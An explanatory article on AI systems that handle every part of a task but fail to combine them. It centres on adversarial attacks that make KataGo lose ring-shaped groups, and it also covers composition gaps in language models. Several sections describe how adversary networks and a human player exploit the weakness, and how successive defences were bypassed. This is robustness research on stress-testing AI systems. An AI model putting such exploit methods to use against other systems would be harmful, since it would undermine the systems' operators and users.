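# AI systems that master the parts of a task but fail to combine them

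## What does it mean to master the parts and fail at the whole?

Some machine-learning systems handle every part of a task well but fail when they have to combine the parts. The best-known example is KataGo, a freely available program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and is stronger than any human professional. It can lose a large group of its own stones when that group closes into a ring, and it often estimates that it is almost certain to win until a move or so before the capture. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a second program trained to steer KataGo into such positions. This program wins more than 97% of its games against KataGo but loses to human amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author of the paper, learned the strategy from the game records and used it to beat several leading programs without a computer's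 help. He is one level below the top amateur rank, according to Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, fail in a way that looks similar. A small model may name Denmark as Hamlet's country and Copenhagen as Denmark's capital, but answer "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports this as a typical error in three small models.

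In both tasks, a part is a piece that an examiner can test separately, such as one fact, one step of a calculation or one local position on a Go board. The whole is the full task, whose answer depends on several parts together. An examiner who tested only the parts would pass the system in either case.

### The rules of Go that matter

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026), a paper on Go-playing language models, defines a group as stones of one colour connected horizontally or vertically, but not diagonally. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board, so an empty point at one end of a group can keep a stone at the far end in play.

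In Go, an eye is an empty space that a group encloses. A group with only one eye can still be captured, because the opponent can fill all the liberties outside and then play inside the eye as the capturing move. A second, separate eye makes the group safe. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (2026) explains that the opponent can never fill both eyes, because a stone in either one would have no liberty of its own while the other stays open.

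A ring group is a connected chain of stones that closes into a large loop. (Papers call it a "cyclic group", a term unrelated to the cyclic groups of algebra.) A miniature ring of eight stones around a single empty point, in the open board, has twelve liberties outside and one inside. The rings that KataGo loses are much bigger and have enemy stones inside them. The rings' liberties are scattered along both edges, so a player has to follow a ring all the way round to tell whether it is in danger. This is tedious but not hard, and a beginner could do it by tracing the ring with a finger.

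### Networks and language models

KataGo judges positions with a neural network, and a language model is a neural network too. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers, called weights, which training gradually changes until the outputs fit the examples. The operations are arranged in layers, and each layer uses the numbers from the previous layer to compute new ones. These intermediate numbers are called activations.

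KataGo mainly uses a convolutional network, which applies the same small filter at every point of the board. The filter covers only a point and its near neighbours, so information about distant stones mostly has to pass through many layers. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, lets each position draw on distant positions within a single layer.

Language models acquire most of their knowledge through next-token training, in which the network predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more likely. The model stores what it retains in these weights. It can also draw on the context, which is the text a user supplies along with a question, without any change to the weights. Many models also write out intermediate steps before the answer, which is called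 written reasoning or chain of thought. This can change the nature of a test, because a model that first writes down "Denmark" has turned one two-part question into two simple ones.

Researchers sometimes look inside a network with a probe, a small classifier they train to read some property from the activations, such as whether a certain point on the board holds a black stone. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

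### Measuring the gap

Ofir Press and colleagues put a number on this kind of failure in 2022, with OpenAI's GPT-3 models, and called it the compositionality gap. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, repeated the measurement with newer models and more kinds of question. The version they plot, here called the composition gap, looks only at the cases in which a model gets every tested part right, and asks in what share of them it gets the whole wrong:

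> composition gap = (cases with every part right and the whole wrong) ÷ (cases with every part right)

Suppose a model attempts 100 two-part questions. It gets both parts right in 80 of them, and in 48 of those 80 it also gets the whole right. The gap is the share of the 80 where it fails the whole, which is 32/80, or 40%. The calculation excludes the other 20 questions because they can't fairly test whether a model can combine parts it hasn't mastered.

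*Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the usual gap as a drop in accuracy from single questions to combined ones, which can change even when the share does not. Suppose the model misses exactly one part in each of the 20 discarded questions, but still reaches the right final answer in 5 of them through a guess or a shortcut. Its accuracy is then 180 out of 200, or 90%, on the parts and 53% on the wholes, a drop of 37 points. With 15 lucky answers instead of 5, the drop would shrink to 27 points, although the model would be no better at combining the parts and the share would still be 40%.

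Qwen3-1.7B, one of the three small models in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, answered both parts of all 20 two-part chains correctly but only 12 of the 20 combined questions, a gap of 40%. With a second phrasing of the combined questions, it got 14 right. Because the set is so small, those two extra correct answers reduced the gap to 30%.

### Missing skills

The description "masters the parts but fails at the whole" should exclude a system that cannot do one of the parts, because that system lacks a skill and the remedy is to supply it. But a single correct answer is weak evidence that a model can reliably produce a fact. The model may have been lucky, or it may produce the fact only when the question is worded a certain way.

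Yu and colleagues therefore used a stricter test. They counted a wrong answer to a combined question as a failure to combine only if the model had answered each sub-question correctly by itself and each underlying fact correctly and consistently across several rewordings. The consistency requirement removed 15% to 44% of the cases that passed the sub-question test, and it lowered the overall failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 points, depending on the model. Unreliable knowledge thus explains some of the apparent composition gap in these models, but not most of it. Three base models, which were trained to predict the next token but not to follow instructions, answered the factual questions so inconsistently that fewer than five cases remained at any chain length. Their wrong answers to combined questions are therefore not evidence about combining. Even the stricter failure rate is an upper bound,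 because it also counts answers in a garbled format as failures.

### Compounding error

A long task can fail through compounding error, in which small, independent chances of error at each step account for the whole failure. If a task has *N* steps and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, they all succeed with probability *p*ᴺ. A system that is 95% reliable at each of ten steps finishes the task about 60% of the time, since 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that at 99% per step, the chance of completing every step without error drops below one half at 69 steps.

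If the system completes the ten-step task 58% of the time, failures on the individual steps are enough to explain the result. Only a result well below 60%, such as 30%, points to a failure of integration. How far below it must be depends on the number of runs. With 100 runs, chance alone can easily put the result anywhere between about 50% and 70%.

The chance of completing all ten steps without error is the product of each step's chance of success *given that every earlier step went right*. If this product is below 0.95¹⁰, at least one step succeeds less than 95% of the time even when all the earlier steps went right, so that step is harder within the task than it was alone. Earlier mistakes cannot explain this, because each step's chance is based only on runs with no mistakes before it.

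Such slips also contribute to the composition gap. A model that reproduces each of two correct answers only 95% of the time will get about 10% of two-part questions wrong even if it has no particular trouble combining them, so a 10% gap is unremarkable. For independent slips alone to produce a 40% gap, the model would have to fail on each part more than one time in five, and repeating the part questions would quickly reveal that.

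The baseline assumes that step accuracy stays constant throughout the task, that errors are independent, and that the system never corrects itself. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) states these assumptions, but its own experiments find that language models' step accuracy varies and that models may correct their mistakes. Models can do better than the baseline predicts. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test from the software company Postman, Wan, Nourian and colleagues gave models chains of up to 20 linked operations on simulated web services. GPT-5.5 averaged 94.9% on the single operations, which predicts a success rate of about 35% on chains of 20, but it completed 72.7% of those chains. Part of the gap is probably an artefact, because the grading of chains skips some checks that single operations have to pass. Correlated errors probably explain another part, since a model that handles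 the early operations in a given setting tends to handle the later ones too, which concentrates the failures in the same few runs.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, therefore treats independent compounding as a useful null model, not an established law. A system that scores exactly the *p*ᴺ this model predicts may still have trouble with integration, because correlation between steps raises the success rate and can offset the loss.

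### Adversarial inputs

The word "adversarial" describes how someone found a failure and leaves open what kind of failure it is. An adversary is a program or person that searches for inputs on which a particular system fails, and those failures need not have anything to do with parts and wholes. Before they found the ring attack, Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that induced KataGo, when it played without look-ahead search, to pass too early and lose on points. A simple hard-coded restriction on passing stopped that attack completely. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, later found a "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. Neither attack needs a ring. Conversely, nobody had to search for the Hamlet question, which a curious child might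 ask.

### Superhuman and merely competent

KataGo is superhuman at Go, while most language models in the controlled studies are only competent at the parts. Yu and colleagues used models with 7 to 13 billion weights, and the models that had trouble with Hamlet's country had between one and two billion, which is tiny by 2026 standards. Some studies do include large models, but with written reasoning switched off and very easy parts. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) listed the links of a random network in the prompt. Three large models could name a direct neighbour of a given point 99–100% of the time, but a point two links away only 9–40% of the time. Reading one link off a list is not mastery comparable to KataGo's at Go, so the two kinds of case should not be equated without an argument.

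The language-model and Go cases also differ in what counts as a part. In the language-model studies, the researchers list the parts in advance and grade them, so the gap is a definite number. Go has no such list. One could say that KataGo reads local fights superbly but fails to add them up around the ring, which would make this a failure to combine. But Tseng and colleagues describe it as a failure to represent a shape that amateurs easily learn. If recognising a ring is itself a part, then KataGo lacks that part, and the most famous example of the pattern is a missing skill instead. Wins and losses alone can't show which description is right, because the ring would be captured either way.

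## How can weak players beat superhuman Go programs?

KataGo chooses a move in two stages. Its neural network first produces a probability for each possible next move (the policy) and an estimate of KataGo's chance of winning (the value). A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then plays out possible continuations and runs the network on each new position. Every position it examines counts as one visit. To decide which move to follow next, the search takes the one with the highest score:

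> score = V + α · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here V is the average value estimate over the positions examined after the move, P is the policy's probability for the move, N is the number of positions examined so far from the current position onward, n is the number examined after the move, and α is a constant. The second term favours plausible moves with few visits and shrinks as n grows. When the search reaches its visit limit, KataGo usually plays the move with the most visits.

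Every number that goes into V comes from the network, except the results of finished games. If the network rates an endangered ring as safe, nearly all continuations get high values, which do little to direct the search toward the one move that would save the ring. The search can correct the mistake only by following a line of play until the network's estimate changes, which often happens just before the ring is captured.

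### Training against a frozen opponent

Wang and colleagues kept KataGo fixed and trained a second, much smaller network to beat it. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. The adversary learned only from its own turns, rather than from both sides' moves as in ordinary self-play, because the aim was to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.

The adversary's search also differed from that of a self-play program, which predicts its opponent's replies with its own policy because the opponent is a copy of itself. On its own turns, the adversary's search used a formula like the one above. At positions with KataGo to move, it drew the reply from the policy given by KataGo's network. This wrongly treats KataGo as a player that doesn't search, but simulating KataGo's full search at each of those positions would have multiplied the computation by KataGo's number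 of visits.

A network that starts from random weights loses every game against a strong opponent and learns slowly. Wang and colleagues therefore trained their adversary first against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one each time the adversary won more than half its games. After facing eleven versions that played without search, the adversary played the strongest of them with 2 visits per move, then 4, then 8, and so on up to 131,072. At these steps it had to win 75% of its games before moving on.

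The adversary learned to capture rings without being told to. At about 220 million training steps, it was beating KataGo playing without search by capturing large groups that were short of liberties, most of which were not rings. It won almost no games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps it mostly captured rings, but it started to win consistently against an opponent that used search only near 500 million.

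Training the adversary took about 2,220 days of computing on one V100, a graphics processor common in AI research at the time. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's training took at least 15,881 such days, so the adversary used at most about 14% as much computing. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing, won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

### A ring from start to capture

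In a typical game that the team's Go expert analysed, KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary played poor moves from the start, and KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. A strong human in KataGo's position would also have had a large advantage.

At move 20 the adversary began to build a small, square group in one quarter of the board. The group would normally be judged dead, because KataGo could capture it whenever it needed to. Elsewhere the adversary stayed close to the edges and left the centre to KataGo. At move 74 it began using the small group. Over the next hundred or so moves, KataGo's stones in the top left formed a ring around that group, while the adversary gradually surrounded the ring from outside.

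Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves that a player with a few months' experience might find, and it would still have won by a huge margin. After that move, it could no longer save the ring. The game went on for another 109 moves, but KataGo had no way to make up the loss.

In a typical loss, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game, then collapses late. The adversary's estimates for the same games are less extreme and change much more slowly.

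The attack can also fail after the ring has formed. In all ten of the adversary's losses that the expert examined, the adversary had built a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four, it could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn, but played elsewhere. In the other six, KataGo broke out, mostly with moves natural for any player tidying up a won game, so these escapes are weak evidence that KataGo had detected the danger.

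### How far more search helps

The adversary won all of more than a thousand games against KataGo without search. When KataGo used 4,096 visits, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the normal program and 95.7% of 1,052 against a version with the restriction on passing. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman at a little over 128 visits. The adversary also won 82% of 50 games at one million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million. Because the sample is small, the true rate at ten million could be anywhere between about 58% and 84%. Even 58% would be remarkable, since KataGo needs more than an hour per move at that setting on a high-end home computer.

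More search helps, though slowly. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost, found the last position in each from which it could still have won, and gave it more visits there. KataGo chose a losing move in all ten positions with the original 1,600 visits, but a winning move in eight of them with 500,000.

Those games came from an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained against at most 256 visits. The final version trained against far more, and it wins by exploiting mistakes made further ahead of the capture. In samples of 25 wins each, the deciding mistake came on average 6.4 moves before the capture in the earlier adversary's games and 8.4 moves before it in the final adversary's wins against ten million visits. The two extra moves matter because each one multiplies the number of possible continuations. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with one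 million visits, it still chose a losing move with one billion.

### A beginner that beats the champion

The adversary is still bad at Go. A co-author who was a novice beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. On the Go server KGS, where anyone could play it for a month, it settled at around 17 kyu, a beginner's rank, after more than 2,300 games. If it were simply a stronger player than KataGo, its wins would not be evidence of a weakness involving rings in particular. But the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the amateurs, and the amateurs beat the adversary, as in rock-paper-scissors. In its games against humans, the adversary was still predicting KataGo's replies rather than a human's, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have changed the results much.

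The adversary also does badly against other programs. Without further training, it won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that learned by self-play. Any win against them is notable for a player of beginner's strength, but these low rates could mean that the weakness is mostly specific to KataGo.

The human results suggest the opposite. Pelrine, the co-author who plays the attack by hand, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, a version of KataGo that someone outside the team had set up. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits per move. To carry out the attack, he places a small group, gets the program to surround it, then surrounds the program's ring of stones and makes the capture certain before the program defends. He must also hold enough of the rest of the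 board for the capture to decide the game. Against KataGo with 100,000 visits per move, he had the inner group in place by move 36 and the ring surrounded by move 122. KataGo resigned at move 210.

Pelrine won even after giving the KGS program nine handicap stones, which are free moves at the start. A professional with that head start would beat any opponent practically every time. Other players have since used ring attacks against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. People can make the attack work against programs that the trained adversary mostly loses to, so the adversary's low win rates are probably due to how closely it was fitted to KataGo's replies, not to those programs being more robust.

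### Teaching KataGo about rings

David Wu, KataGo's creator, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions with a ring attack under way. He chose the positions by hand and added contrasting examples, such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties. By May 2023, the original adversary won 5.9% of 2,000 games against the newest network without search and none of 400 games against the same network with search.

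Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further, against the updated networks. After about 1,155 more processor-days, it won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still won by capturing rings, though in the game they show, the ring was in the middle of one side instead of in a corner. But its win rate against the old, undefended network fell from 97% to 56%, which suggests that the two networks were vulnerable to somewhat different rings.

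Tseng and colleagues repeated the exercise on later networks. By then Wu had added ring positions that online players had found, and the share of such games had grown to a few tenths of a percent. A retrained adversary still won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. The two-stone gift attack won 91% against the same network at 512 visits.

The gift attack is the more fragile of the two. Its win rate falls steeply above about 1,000 visits, and Pelrine could carry it out by hand only when KataGo used a single visit. He and his colleagues suggest this is because KataGo must search the area enough to find the gift attractive, but not enough to reach its harmful result a few moves later. A ring attack needs KataGo only to search too little in the right place, and the attacker can arrange for the deciding mistake to come almost any number of moves before the capture.

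In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to the training data. Against the May 2024 network, the retrained ring adversary won 3% of its games at 4,096 visits, down from 65%, and the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues responded with another adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring. It won 75% of its games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536 visits, about a thousand times the search this network needs to be superhuman.

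### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's seeded positions were a small part of a training run meant mainly to improve KataGo's ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues also tried a more aggressive defence, which started from the undefended 2022 network and ran for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until it could beat the current adversary, and then the adversary trained until it could beat the new KataGo or had used up its computing budget. The adversary was the opponent in 18% of KataGo's training games, and the rest were self-play to preserve general skill.

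The defence worked within each round. With 256 visits, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training on, and with at least modest search it also usually beat all the earlier adversaries. But the ninth adversary, trained against the ninth KataGo, won 59% of its games when KataGo had 4,096 visits and 42% when it had 65,536. The defence also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The original network beat the final one in 66% of games when both had 4,096 visits.

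The ninth adversary had trained alongside this KataGo, which may have given it an advantage. To check this, Tseng and colleagues tested two more adversaries that had not trained against the intermediate versions. At 512 visits, they won 81% and 91% of their games against the final network, again with rings. At 4,096 visits, they won only 4% and 5%.

The table lists the main ring attacks, and its last column gives the attacker's total training compute as a share of the defender's. Tseng and colleagues gave a higher estimate of the compute used in KataGo's early training than Wang and colleagues did, so the table lists the original attack at 10% instead of 14%.

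| KataGo network | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits | At the highest search tested | Relative cost of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no ring training | 97% | 72% (10 million visits) | 10% |
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% (100,000) | 13% |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% (65,536) | 13% |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% (65,536) | 9% |
| After nine rounds | 59% | 42% (65,536) | 26% |

### Why the next variant gets through

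Humans see all these ring attacks as the same attack. The group inside the ring has few liberties and no good way to defend itself, so the player who owns the ring can capture that group before the ring is captured. Someone who has learned this once can apply it to a ring of any size anywhere on the board.

The nine adversaries differed in the features that a human would ignore. The first tended to leave a small living group inside the ring, and the second a very large one. In the middle rounds the inner group was small again, but the adversary first claimed its own territory, then let KataGo enter and cut that group off. The ninth used a tiny diamond of stones that KataGo enclosed in a square. Each time, KataGo learned to handle the variant in its training games, but a moderately different one still beat it.

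Tseng and colleagues conclude that what the networks learn from one variant does not carry over smoothly to the next. A network that had learned the general rule (follow the ring round and count its liberties) would have no trouble with a diamond in place of a square. The networks seem instead to accumulate partial fixes, each of which works for rings that resemble the training examples. Rings can vary independently in size, location, inner group and surrounding stones, so the number of possible rings is enormous, and an attacker needs only one that the fixes miss.

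The fixes overlap to some extent. Each defended network also beat the older adversaries, and two independently defended networks shared part of their weakness. The ninth adversary won 36% of its games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 network, even though it had never trained against that network. Replacing the convolutional network with a transformer did not remove the weakness either.

Tseng and colleagues propose calling a program "human-robust" if there is no point in a game at which a person of ordinary skill, taking over for a few moves and without hindsight, would consistently get a substantially better result. None of the defended programs meets this standard, since an amateur could step in during any of these games and save the ring of stones.

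### Does defence at least make attacks expensive?

One reply is that no program is perfect, and that a defence works if finding attacks takes too much computation. More search and more adversarial training both make attacks harder to find. Wang and colleagues estimated very roughly that their adversary would need 10,000 processor-days of retraining to win 90% of its games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. About 1,200 processor-days had been enough to win 94% against the undefended network. They therefore thought it plausible that much more adversarial training could make the attack impractical.

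Results against the May 2024 network weaken that projection. It had received almost five times as much training on ring positions as the May 2023 network, yet the adversary with the oblong ring needed only 293 days of retraining to reach 75%. The same adversary also did better at high search against the December 2023 network (35% at 65,536 visits) than an adversary trained for 1,098 days specifically to beat that network. So the earlier adversaries needed long training partly because they had settled on an awkward variant and kept refining it, and a defender can't count on the next attacker doing the same.

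Pelrine's attempts by hand followed the same pattern. He needed more than 20 tries to copy the earlier, narrow attack on the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but with the oblong ring he succeeded on the third try at 4,096 visits.

The nine-round experiment supports the reply better. Both fresh adversaries stopped improving while they still won almost no games at 4,096 visits, and the adversary that did succeed at high search took about a quarter as much compute to train as the network it beat. Tseng and colleagues caution against extrapolating from the two that stalled, because the original adversary also made little progress for several hundred processor-days before it suddenly began to win at high search.

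Over those nine rounds, KataGo's side used 282 processor-days and the adversary's side used 5,114, so finding a hole took about eighteen times as much compute as closing a known one. This seems to favour a defender who only has to close known holes, but one who wants to close them before anyone exploits them must also spend the compute to find them. Tseng and colleagues therefore see attack methods that need less compute as one route to a robust program, since these would let the defender train on a much larger collection of attacks.

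The table shows some progress in defending against the attacker, but the progress is uneven.

A successful ring attack took about 2,200 processor-days of computation in 2022 and 3,700 in 2024, and the later one won less often. Over the same period, the computation used to train KataGo almost doubled, so the attack required no more computation relative to its target's training.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

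The May 2024 network appears to be the most recent one for which anyone has published the win rate of a newly trained adversary. KataGo has since moved to larger networks, and its latest major release supports transformers, which its developers describe as generally stronger for the same amount of computation. It is therefore unknown whether a new adversary could beat the current networks, though results up to 2024 suggest that they would resist the published adversaries and lose to a new one. The same uncertainty applies to other programs. Players have shown that FineArt, Golaxy, Sai and Leela Zero were vulnerable, but there seem to be no comparable win rates for current versions.

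KataGo's ordinary strength got a public test in July 2026, when the program played three games in Seoul against Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in the world. Shin lost the first game badly and won the other two, the last by 11.5 points, according to 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) reported that Shin had a two-stone handicap when he won the second game, and that even so he was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game. The headline of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* leaves out this important condition.

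Shin apparently won by ordinary good play rather than with the ring attack, so the match is little evidence of whether the weakness persists, but it does help show how much difference the attack makes. Shin, the best human player, needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo at normal Go, while Pelrine, an amateur, had used the ring attack to beat an earlier KataGo program after giving it a nine-stone head start.

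## Why does a strong Go network misjudge a ring of stones?

KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested in a 2023 online discussion that the network learned a way of counting liberties that gives the right total for a group whose chains of stones have ends, but not for one that closes into a loop.

His explanation starts from KataGo's filters, which cover a 3-by-3 patch of the board and so carry information only one point further in each layer. The natural way to count a long group's liberties is therefore to pass a running total from stone to stone, adding the liberties each stone touches to the total from one side and sending the sum on to the other side.

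### A chain and a ring, with numbers

The numbers in this example illustrate Wu's idea. They are not measurements of what KataGo computes.

Take four connected stones in a row, A to D from west to east, which touch 1, 0, 2 and 1 liberties. In each layer, every stone passes east its own liberties plus whatever came from the west in the layer before, and does the same in the other direction. After three layers the numbers stop changing:

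| Stone | Own liberties | From the west | From the east | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Every stone ends up with the correct total of 4. Further layers don't change this total, because there are no more stones beyond A or D to count. The method also works on a group with branches, as long as each stone's message to a neighbour excludes whatever came from that neighbour.

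Messages passed around a ring of stones never stop, because the ring has no ends. For example, a ring of sixteen stones around a small enemy group might have three liberties in all, each outside the ring and touching one stone. After sixteen layers, the clockwise and counterclockwise messages have each gone all the way round and contain all three liberties, so a stone with no liberty of its own has a total of 6. After 32 layers the total is 12, because each message has gone round twice.

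The opponent needs only three moves to capture this ring, but a count of 12 would make it look safe. KataGo errs in the same direction, judging such rings to be safer than they are.

The network couldn't fix this by stopping the count early. In the example, the total is about right after eight layers, when the two messages have each gone halfway round, but a longer ring would need more layers, and a long chain with ends would need more still. A correct method would have to record where each liberty came from, or which part of the ring a message had already covered. Wu argues that this would use more of the network's capacity, be harder to learn, and hardly ever be useful.

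Small rings are an exception because the network can learn them as shapes. A few layers are enough to cover the whole ring around a one-point eye, and such rings appear constantly.

### Breaking the loop

Wu's main evidence comes from editing positions. He took many positions that KataGo misjudged and changed them so that the surrounding group no longer linked back to itself, and KataGo stopped misjudging them.

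A simple edit would also let the enemy stones inside escape, changing more than one thing about the position. Wu avoided this with a crosscut, a square of four stones in which each colour holds two opposite corners. Replacing a corner stone of the sixteen-stone ring with an enemy stone makes a crosscut and turns the ring into a chain of fifteen stones with two ends. The enemy stones inside still can't escape, because they touch the new stone only diagonally.

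These edits address an objection from another participant in the discussion, who doubted that the loop fully explained the failure because KataGo solves simpler problems that involve liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this supports his view, since KataGo handles inside liberties well unless there is a large loop. In his test positions, it made no difference whether most of the liberties were inside or outside.

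The edits are good evidence that the loop matters, but weaker evidence that the network double counts. A network that had seen very few large rings might also misjudge them, and breaking the loop would make the position familiar. A better test would be to vary the size of a ring while keeping its liberties fixed, since the relay explanation predicts a particular pattern of overcounting and unfamiliarity does not.

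Wu attributes much of the misjudgement to rarity. He estimates that fewer than 0.1% of games contain a large ring that isn't already safe for some other reason. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news. He also reports that starting a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's training games from ring positions dramatically changed its judgement of many such positions within two months, which suggests that they had been much rarer than that in its earlier training.

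He is over 70% confident in the broad claim that convolution and scarce data are the main reason for the failure, but he allows that the details of the counting could be wrong.

When Wu ran Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on test positions by hand, all three also badly misjudged rings, so the weakness probably isn't an accident of KataGo's training. But all these programs use convolution and learned by self-play, so we can't tell from these results which of the two is responsible.

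### A Go program without convolution

Tseng and colleagues separated the two by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a transformer adapted to images, instead of the convolutional network. With that design, a liberty count does not have to pass from neighbour to neighbour. Wu had said beforehand that he had no idea whether this would help.

The network had 16 layers and learned only from self-play games, which took 563 processor-days. The team estimates that it plays at the level of the best professionals when it uses 32,768 visits. The team's web page about the experiment, *Vision transformer*, describes three games against professionals in which the network used twice that many visits. It beat the 7-dan Yilun Yang, then lost to the 4-dan Ryan Li after misplaying a complicated corner opening that had also troubled earlier Go programs. It won the rematch, in which Li agreed to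 avoid that opening.

The transformer program also lost rings. Wang and colleagues' original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games when the program used 512 visits, similar to its low win rate against ELF OpenGo. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of its games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the program by hand at that setting. He gave the stones surrounding the ring plenty of liberties, so that the program would have to detect the danger early to save the ring.

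Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution does not cause the weakness, though they allow that a much deeper transformer might not have it. Their result shows that the weakness can occur without convolution. It also makes distance a less likely cause, because the transformer misjudged rings even on 11-by-11 boards.

The relay itself is harder to rule out. A transformer can read a distant point directly, but it still has to trace the connections through the stones in between to tell whether a liberty there belongs to a given group. It may have learned a similar shortcut.

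With convolution ruled out as the cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that only plays opponents with the same strength and the same way of judging positions may have little reason to explore. If neither side sees that a ring can be captured, neither attacks one, so their games never reveal the error.

### Adding transformer layers to convolution

Ju, Wu (a different Wu) and colleagues got a more encouraging result in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (IJCAI 2025). They built a hybrid network that alternates convolutional blocks, which pick up local patterns, with transformer blocks, which relate distant points. For full-sized Go, they compared a version with seven convolutional blocks and three transformer blocks to a network of ten convolutional blocks, training both on the same million games between strong human players.

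For the main test, Ju and colleagues took 24 of the published games in which Wang and colleagues' adversary had attacked KataGo, and started new games from positions where the ring was already on the board. Each network played 30 games from each position against the adversary. The attack succeeded in 70.4% of games against the convolutional network and in 23.9% against the hybrid. The hybrid did better from all 24 positions, but the attack's success rate against it ranged from 0% to 50% depending on the position.

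Each network also had an extra output trained to predict who would own each point at the end of the game, which gave a direct test of its judgement. The average squared error on the ring games fell from 2.58 with the convolutional network to 1.07 with the hybrid, on a scale where 4 means complete confidence in the wrong owner. In about half of the 24 games, the convolutional network's error was above 3, so it was confidently wrong about these rings rather than merely unsure. The hybrid sharply reduced most of these errors, but not all.

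### How both results can be true

Tseng and colleagues trained their adversary further against the new network, while Ju and colleagues used the adversary without further training. The pure transformer lost only 2.5% of its games to an adversary that had not trained against it, but 78% to one that had. The hybrid's 23.9% is therefore probably a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve.

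The choice of positions also favours the hybrid. The 24 games come from attacks on KataGo, so they contain rings that a convolutional network misjudged, and another convolutional network is likely to misjudge them too.

Even so, the hybrid's advantage is probably real. Both of Ju and colleagues' networks learned from the same games, so the data can't explain the difference between them. Adding transformer layers is also different from removing convolution. In their experiments on a 9-by-9 board, a hybrid won 60.8% of its games against a set of KataGo networks, a purely convolutional network won 54.6%, and a pure transformer won 39.9%. A hybrid that began with a transformer block also did badly, at 43.9%. Combining distant information seems to help most after convolution has processed local patterns, and a pure transformer has to learn to do both from scratch.

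Ju and colleagues' results are also evidence that self-play is not the only cause, although they do not draw this conclusion. Their convolutional network never played against itself during training, yet it lost 70% of the ring games. They suggest that self-play training might make the hybrid more robust, the opposite of what we would expect if Tseng and colleagues' suspicion were correct.

The vulnerable networks all saw few large rings in training, whether the games came from self-play or from people. Rarity can't be the whole explanation either, because 18% of the training games in Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds of defence were against a ring attacker, and new ring attacks still succeeded. Most plausibly, a general rule for rings is hard to learn, convolution makes it harder, and a network almost never needs the rule in ordinary games. This explanation is close to Wu's broad claim, but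 it gives convolution a smaller role than he did.

The misjudgment is a failure to combine parts if the network relays liberty counts, and so has every part of the answer, but adds them up wrongly. It is a missing skill if the network never counts the ring's liberties and instead treats large connected groups as safe because they nearly always are.

### Ladders

The ladder is another well-known Go pattern that depends on distant stones. One player chases a group diagonally across the board, leaving it one liberty after each attacking move. The group escapes if the zigzag runs into a friendly stone, which may be on the other side of the board. Otherwise it is captured at the edge. Beginners learn to read ladders early, by following the zigzag with their eyes. Tian and colleagues reported in 2019 that their program, ELF OpenGo, had trouble with ladders.

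To test their two networks on ladders, Ju and colleagues froze each one and trained a probe, a small extra output, on about 1.66 million ladders from human games to predict whether the chased group would escape. They then tested the probe on another 166,500 ladders. It was right 59.2% of the time on the convolutional network and 80.0% on the hybrid. Half of the ladders succeed, so always giving the same confident answer would score 50%. The convolutional network's score may understate how much information about ladders it encodes, because the test counted low-confidence answers as wrong.

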